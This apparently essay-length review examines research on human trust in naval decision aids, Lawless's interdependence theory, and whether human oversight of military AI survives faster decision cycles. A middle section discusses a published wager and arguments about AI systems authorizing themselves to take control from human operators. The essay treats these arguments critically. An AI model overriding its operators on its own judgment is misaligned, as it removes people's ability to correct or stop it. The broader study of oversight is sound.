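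An operator's aversion to risk is easy to mistake for distrust of the aid. Suppose a vehicle can go to a nearby target for a certain 50 points, or try for a distant one worth 100 points with a 60 percent chance of arriving in time. The second is worth 60 points on average, so an aid that maximizes the average will recommend it. An operator who chooses the certain 50 may believe the aid's numbers but dislike the gamble. A researcher who counted only rejected recommendations would record this as under-reliance. If the aid accounted for the operator's attitude to risk, a rejection would be better evidence of distrust.

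For *Near-Perfect Automation* (2021), Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, including Sibley and Coyne, had 73 people monitor three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The researchers planted the automation's only two errors, a missed target and a false alarm. Only 34 percent of participants correctly identified the miss, while 67 percent identified the false alarm.

A false alarm draws attention to the thing that needs checking, but when automation misses a target, the person has to find it without any prompt. The watch officer faces the same difficulty with a dangerous boat near the bottom of the list. However, each participant saw only one failure of each kind, so some of the gap may be due to when the two failures occurred or how hard those particular images were. With 73 people, the 34 percent also has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, though even at the top of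 that range most people would not notice the miss.

Participants also rated their trust, which rose among those who missed the failures and fell among those who detected them. Everyone had watched the same two faults, so the ratings partly reflected how much each person had noticed. A high average rating from a crew could mean that an aid is reliable or that nobody has noticed its mistakes.

The automation was right almost all the time, so an operator who missed a failure was not necessarily badly calibrated. Foroughi and colleagues conclude that designers should reconsider the operator's role in such systems. The result supports this conclusion, because people are poor safeguards against very rare failures.

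In the eye-tracking data, participants who detected the failures looked at the center feed for longer and returned to it more often. Those who caught the false alarm also had a more complex scan pattern in the two minutes centered on it. But one of those minutes came after the false alarm began, so the complex scanning may have resulted from noticing something odd. Foroughi and colleagues recommend measuring operators' state in real time and giving them individual help. To do that, a system would have to recognize inattention using only data from before a failure.

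An earlier experiment had a design better suited to studying calibration. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people monitor several automated displays that were 70, 85 and 95 percent reliable, under high and low workload. Someone who trusted every display at the average of about 83 percent would overrate the least reliable by 13 points and underrate the most reliable by 12, and a single trust score for the whole screen would hide both errors. With this design, researchers can check whether people watch the least reliable display most closely.

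### Feedback and its limits

Abbass, Petraki and colleagues (2015), in *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, summarize experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, who worked outside NRL. People tended to trust an aid too much before using it and to rely on it too little afterward, even when it outperformed them. Continuous feedback comparing the aid's performance with their own eliminated this under-reliance.

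The participants in *Near-Perfect Automation* had the opposite problem. Feedback that the automation was almost always right would have been accurate, but it might have made them even less watchful. Overall scores also don't show when to rely on an aid. In the earlier fishing-fleet example, the aid and the officer did about equally well overall, so only separate scores for open water and fishing fleets would have helped. Such scores would be hard to keep at sea, where the right answer often stays unknown.

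Dzindolet's results are also a reason for caution about short experiments, since the direction of people's errors changed with experience. Forty minutes is much shorter than a normal watch. Trained operators might detect more misses because they know what a target looks like, or fewer if they had stopped looking after months without a failure.

The stakes matter too. Kohn and colleagues describe experiments that create a risk by paying bonuses for performance or by exposing a simulated convoy to attack. Both risks are far smaller than that of losing a real ship. The greater risk could make an officer check more carefully or leave them too busy to check at all.

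A questionnaire also cannot replace a record of what people do. In a U.S. Army report, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) still describe the match between stated trust and actual use of automation as unclear.

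## Theory and public argument about trust and control

NRL's experiments with operators scored people one at a time. William Lawless argues that one can learn little about a team from such scores. He has developed a theory of interdependence, partly during summers at NRL, and has edited a series of books around it with Mittu, Sofge and others. Interdependence means that each team member's actions change what the others can or should do. For example, if the watch officer turns the ship toward one suspicious boat, the software has to rerank the other 39 vessels, and the new ranking affects where the officer looks next.

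Mittu co-wrote the editorial in Lawless, Sofge and Lofaro's collection *Interdisciplinary approaches to the structure and performance of interdependent autonomous human machine teams* (2023). Its premise comes from the U.S. National Academy of Sciences: a team's performance is "not decomposable to, or an aggregation of, individual performances". The fishing-fleet example makes this plausible. The officer alone judged 80 vessels in 100 correctly and the aid 79, but together they scored anything from 70 to 89, depending on when the officer followed the aid, so nobody could predict the joint score from the separate ones. A record of each decision would fully explain the joint score, though, so this version of the premise is a reason to keep better records, and team performance can still be measured.

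Lawless goes further. In Lawless, Moskowitz and Doctor's *A Quantum-like Model of Interdependence for Embodied Human–Machine Teams* (2023), he and two NRL researchers suggest that a team's inner workings may be "forever obscured" to outsiders and members alike. Lawless (2019), in *The Interdependence of Autonomous Human-Machine Teams*, divides interdependence into three effects:

- Bistability: a situation supports two opposed views, and a person can hold only one of them at a time.
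- A measurement problem: a questionnaire records one person's view and loses what arises between people.
- Non-factorability: nobody can trace a joint result back to each member's share, much as a court may struggle to divide the blame for a divorce.

The model for this is quantum entanglement, in which physicists can know everything about a pair of particles without knowing anything definite about either one. Lawless and his NRL colleagues borrow the mathematics but do not claim that crews obey quantum mechanics.

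### From entropy to a formula

Entropy, in information theory, measures how uncertain an outcome is. Lawless (2022), in *Interdependent Autonomous Human–Machine Systems*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. If A and B act independently, their joint entropy is the sum of their separate entropies: S(A,B) = S(A) + S(B).
2. When they become a team, each limits what the other does. They have fewer degrees of freedom, and S(A,B) ≤ S(A) + S(B).
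3. A perfect team acts as a single unit. Its degrees of freedom fall to one, and since the logarithm of one is zero, its structure produces no entropy.
4. A team that spends little energy on holding itself together has more left for its task.

Lawless calls the cost of holding together structural entropy production (SEP) and the most the team can achieve maximum entropy production (MEP). In 2019 he had written that there was no equation for teams yet. By 2022 he had one:

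C ≈ ΔSEP × ΔMEP

Here C is roughly constant and Δ stands for uncertainty. In the best teams, uncertainty about structure approaches zero and the other term grows without limit, while in the worst teams the reverse happens.

Taken literally, this formula rates a team as best when its output is extremely uncertain, whether or not that output is high. A crew that finds 30 smugglers' boats one month and 2 the next has a more uncertain output than one that finds 20 every month, but most commanders would prefer the steady crew.

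The inequality in step 2 also holds for any two sources of information, including useless pairs. Suppose each of two lookouts reports "boat" half the time and "no boat" half the time, so each has one bit of entropy. If they work independently, their joint entropy is two bits. If one repeats the other's reports, it falls to one bit, although the second lookout contributes nothing. Lawless considers such redundancy harmful, so low joint entropy can't be enough to identify a good team. He also describes a quarreling team as one whose entropy exceeds the sum of its members' entropies, which is impossible under the standard measure. He must mean some other quantity, and the theory needs a way to measure it in a working crew.

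Lawless and his co-authors are fairly open about this weakness. In the 2023 editorial, they concede that the tradeoff between structure and performance "may be a mathematical cul-de-sac", but add that they have applied it to deception, mergers and much else. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that Lawless himself has pointed out the lack of a formal mathematical foundation and calls for models that reassign tasks as conditions change.

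### Oil companies, armies and fighter pilots

Most of the data for the theory come from companies and countries. In 2017 Exxon and Sinopec produced about the same amount of oil, but Exxon had about an eighth as many employees. Lawless treats Sinopec's extra workers as redundant and concludes that redundancy impairs teamwork. But head count also depends on how much work a company contracts out and what it does besides pumping oil.

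A similar comparison found that freer countries had smaller armed forces, and that redundancy was associated with corruption. It treated a larger force as a sign of worse teamwork, but a country with dangerous neighbors may need a large army even if its soldiers cooperate well.

In the Middle East and North Africa, countries with higher human development scores ranked higher for patents (r = −0.81, negative because the best rank is 1), as did freer countries (r = −0.60). Wealth could explain much of this, and a country isn't a team the way an officer and a decision aid are.

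An earlier study of U.S. Air Force fighter pilots found that training in air combat predicted who won, while scores on a test of classroom knowledge did not. The pilots flew single-seat aircraft, so the study used the kind of individual measure that is unreliable according to the theory. Lawless reconciles the finding with the patent data by arguing that physical and mental skills are independent. He may be right, but these opposite results give the theory little support because it can accommodate both.

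In *Quantum-Like Interdependence Theory Advances Autonomous Human–Machine Teams (A-HMTs)*, Lawless (2020) compared how far five oil companies' shares had fallen over the year with how far they fell on one day of the March 2020 oil shock. After adjusting for revenue per employee, he obtained an R² of 0.97. Five companies is a very small sample, and the fall over the year presumably includes the fall on that day, so the two figures would have been related anyway.

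Jonathon Cummings's research on 500 science teams is more relevant, because it concerns actual teams. Lawless reports that the best of them were highly interdependent and the worst were interdisciplinary. All their members were human, though. Lawless and Moskowitz (2025), in *An Entropy Approach to Interdependent Human–Machine Teams*, acknowledge that extending the theory to machines raises "more questions than answers", and they repeat an old complaint that interdependence is too hard to manipulate in a laboratory. Partial tests still look feasible. Researchers could give some crews an aid that reports every change in its assessment, give others one that reports only when asked, and compare how many dangerous boats each group missed.

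### Designing and testing a team

Even if the formula fails, the premise leads to practical advice, including that a machine should keep its partner informed. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to Lawless's account of the official investigation, the car detected her six seconds before the impact and tried to brake 1.3 seconds before it, but Uber's engineers had disconnected the automatic brakes to make the ride smoother. The operator saw her one second before the impact and braked one second after it. Lawless calls the car a poor teammate because it never passed on what it had detected.

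The Harvard Journal of Law & Technology has published a different reading, in which an operator disengages because the system works most of the time, and so is least able to react when it fails. The operator then takes the blame as a "liability sponge". The two readings are compatible, since an early alert might have helped even an inattentive operator, but an engineer could design that alert without any theory of teams.

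Lawless also advises against giving a team more members than its task requires, which could conflict with human oversight. If an officer checks an aid that is right 98 times in 100, the check is redundant 98 times. Removing the officer would make the team smaller and usually faster, but the two errors would go unchecked.

The entropy argument also has a consequence for selecting team members. If individual records can't show who will work well together, the only way to find out is to try combinations. For a navy, this would mean testing a decision aid with the crews who will use it as well as on its own, which seems sensible even if one rejects the argument.

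*A Mathematical Theory of Human Machine Teaming* (2017) proposes a stricter test. According to the paper, human-machine teams often do worse than either the person or the machine would alone, and the test requires that they never do. Among the officers who use the aid in the fishing-fleet example, only the one who follows it just in open water passes. Because the test requires separate scores for the officer and the aid, it is easy to use but awkward for Lawless's theory.

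Lawless also favors debate when the right course is uncertain. In his main case study, two federal agencies were deadlocked for nearly seven years over closing tanks of radioactive waste, until a citizens' board publicly demanded that they settle. Closure then resumed almost at once. One case can't show that debate produces better decisions, and a watch officer may have only minutes to decide. But the 2023 editorial suggests a form of debate that might suit command, in which an AI-assisted "red team" would challenge a battlefield decision before anyone carried it out.

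### Tools or teammates

On one view, a decision aid is a tool, however clever it is, even though it and its user affect each other. A radar set and its operator also affect each other, but people don't call the radar a colleague. A decision aid has only the goals its designers gave it, loses nothing if the ship sinks, and can't be court-martialed. Calling it a teammate may also encourage an officer to expect loyalty or common sense from it, and the officer could then rely on it too much.

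Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, accept that machines are deterministic and that the line between automation and autonomy depends on the human observer, but they argue that people behave differently toward different machines. A pilot uses an autopilot much as one selects a floor in an elevator, but would probably recoil from a dangerous mission with a drone in place of a trusted wingman. The pilot can easily verify what the autopilot does, but has to judge whether the drone will help when needed and whether it understands the threat as the pilot does. People make such judgments with habits they developed for cooperating with one another.

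Lyons and colleagues argue that a machine counts as a teammate only if it takes on a role, communicates and makes its intentions clear. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) similarly argues that pairing an operator with an autonomous agent does not by itself make a team.

The reply is persuasive about psychology but does not address the point about responsibility. If a drone fails its pilot, someone other than the drone must answer for it. Much of the design work can go ahead without settling whether the machine is a tool or a teammate. In the 2023 collection, Matthew Johnson's team uses graphs of a joint activity to work out how its members depend on one another, which is useful in either case.

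The books Mittu co-edited have moved steadily toward treating machines as teammates. *Robust Intelligence and Trust in Autonomous Systems* (2016) described a robot that estimated how much a person trusted it. *Putting AI in the Critical Loop*, published in February 2024, covered trust in both directions. According to Pasquini, future AI may also need to trust people. Mittu said then that the topic matters to the Navy because the Navy may widely adopt AI in "high consequence applications". The title of the 2025 book refers to a two-way relationship.

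### A wager on who takes control

A machine that can judge a person untrustworthy raises the question of whether it may act on that judgment. In 2019 Sofge, Lawless and Mittu published a wager in *AI Magazine* on whether a self-authorizing AI system will take control from a human operator. The wager ran in the AI Bookie column, which collects predictions precise enough for someone to judge. *Betting on bets*, a 2021 article by the column's editors, Welty, Paritosh and Bollacker, mentions a bet on autonomous weapons that appears to be this one. It traces the bet to a 2018 symposium but gives neither the deadline nor the sides the bettors took. No outcome seems to have been published by December 2026.

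Lawless's papers contain arguments for and against letting machines take control from humans. In favor, he cites a fighter jet that takes over when hard maneuvers make its pilot black out. He would extend this to cases like the 2015 Germanwings flight, whose copilot deliberately crashed it and killed everyone aboard. In *Bidirectional Human-AI/Machine Collaborative and Autonomous Teams*, he adds the case of an F-35 that flew 60 miles unguided in 2023 after its pilot ejected. Against it, he cites a *New York Times* editorial warning that enemies could hack such systems, and the UN Secretary-General's call to ban machines that take lives without human involvement.

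Letting software take control is easiest to justify when the pilot has blacked out, because an unconscious pilot has no plan to overrule. The Germanwings copilot was awake, so software would have had to infer that he meant to crash. It could wrongly infer the same about a pilot making an emergency descent. In the two Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, software acting on faulty sensor data repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. An argument for letting software take control to save a crew also does not justify letting it take control to fire a weapon.

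The bet's wording also matters. If the fighter jet counts, machines have already taken control from people. But its engineers authorized it to do so in advance, under fixed conditions, so it arguably did not authorize itself. The editors usually judge bets by counting how many papers at major AI conferences support each side, but that would measure researchers' opinions more than what any machine had done.

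### What Mittu said about machine learning

Mittu was more cautious in public. He told Chen (2019), in *AI Researcher Offers Insight on Promise, Pitfalls of Machine Learning*, that people were paying too much attention to deep learning, which trains networks with many layers to recognize patterns. He said that nobody fully understood how these networks reached their answers and that few scientific methods could predict when they would fail. Changing a few pixels could make a network mistake a dog for a rabbit.

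He then described a case much like that of the watch officer, in which a system on a ship's bridge classifies a small object on the horizon as a fast attack craft, but the officer knows that the system can be wrong because of a few uncertain pixels. Mittu said that a person would have to look further, and that there "may always need to be a human in the loop" when the risk is high.

Mittu was also concerned about data. In a project to detect ships engaged in illegal activity, no single model worked worldwide, because behavior varied with the class of vessel, the owner and the season. Ships could also broadcast false positions. In October 2019 he told Federal News Network about NRL's search for ways to train algorithms when reliable data are scarce. In *Naval Research Lab Working on Efforts to Improve AI Training* (Rivers, 2019), he said it was "not really clear how much data is needed" for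 which problems, and that the Defense Department should learn from what worked in industry.

His complaint about deep learning has held up worst. Deep networks have since driven most of the progress in AI, and models trained on very broad data can often do a new task with few or no examples. That partly resolves his question about scarce data, though a navy still has few recordings of real attacks. His advice to combine learning with reasoning has held up better. In a 2023 paper, Lawless and his NRL colleagues quoted the view that large real-world problems involving many agents were "currently unsolvable". That view is also out of date, since teams of AI agents now complete long software projects.

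A better model will not solve the problem of false positions if it is trained on a ship's false broadcasts. Mittu also expected operators to lose trust in algorithms that became unreliable. That may be too optimistic, since in *Near-Perfect Automation* trust rose among the people who missed the failures.

In 2020 Lawless concluded that a machine must be able to explain itself to its teammates in causal language, "however imperfectly". Current models do this fluently, but they can still be opaque because their explanations may not match the process that produced the answer. This makes it more important to know whether an explanation helps, and the 2025 book edited by Lawless and colleagues has a chapter on the pitfalls of current ways of evaluating explanations.

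Counting how often people accept a machine's advice can be misleading. Lyons and colleagues cite an experiment in which compliance doubled once participants saw why a route planner recommended redirecting a drone. Whether that was an improvement depends on how often the planner was right. In an invented example, officers facing yes-or-no decisions accept 70 percent of correct recommendations and 40 percent of wrong ones without explanations. With explanations, they accept 90 percent of correct recommendations and 70 percent of wrong ones.

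| Aid is right | Officers right without explanations | Officers right with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 68% | 78% |
| 60% of the time | 66% | 66% |
| 40% of the time | 64% | 54% |

These explanations would look helpful in an evaluation that used only familiar cases, where the aid is usually right, but they would do harm in the first week of a war, when the aid might be wrong more often than not. Asking officers whether the explanations were clear would not show whether they helped or did harm.

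### Speed and checking in 2026

In July 2026 the acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, signed a Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence. According to Pat Host's summary on ExecutiveGov, the strategy is meant to speed up the decisions of sailors and officers. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy likewise calls for an "AI-first" force. Speed has military value because even a correct decision is useless if it comes too late to act on.

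Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses warned the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in Congress on September 16 that people may be unable to keep up with AI targeting. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes. She said the person who approves a strike may lack the time or information to challenge the recommendation, and that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said it can become hard to tell whether anyone exercised real judgment before a strike.

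The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The witnesses worried that a system could formally meet this requirement even if the human exercised no real judgment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes a similar point about automation bias, arguing that human oversight stops protecting anyone once the person treats the machine's suggestion as a decision they cannot challenge. It calls for deliberate friction wherever AI enters such decisions.

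Speeding up the work can leave less time for checking or more, depending on which part gets faster. Suppose a proper check takes five minutes. If the system recommends a target every ten minutes, an officer can check them all. If it recommends one every minute, the officer can check only one in five and must either approve the rest unchecked or let them wait. But if AI cuts the search for a single target from three hours to ten minutes, the commander can spend half an hour checking the result and still decide more than two hours sooner.

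Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, told the commission that the degree of autonomy should not be the only concern. He wanted policymakers to ask how a system fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterward. He described two problems that Mittu had raised seven years earlier: small changes in input can still produce very different outputs, and it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system arrived at a recommendation.

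An audit would need more than a log of approvals, because an officer who approves every recommendation may have a very good aid or may have stopped checking it. The Navy could tell the difference in exercises by planting a few wrong recommendations and counting how many the officer caught at each speed.
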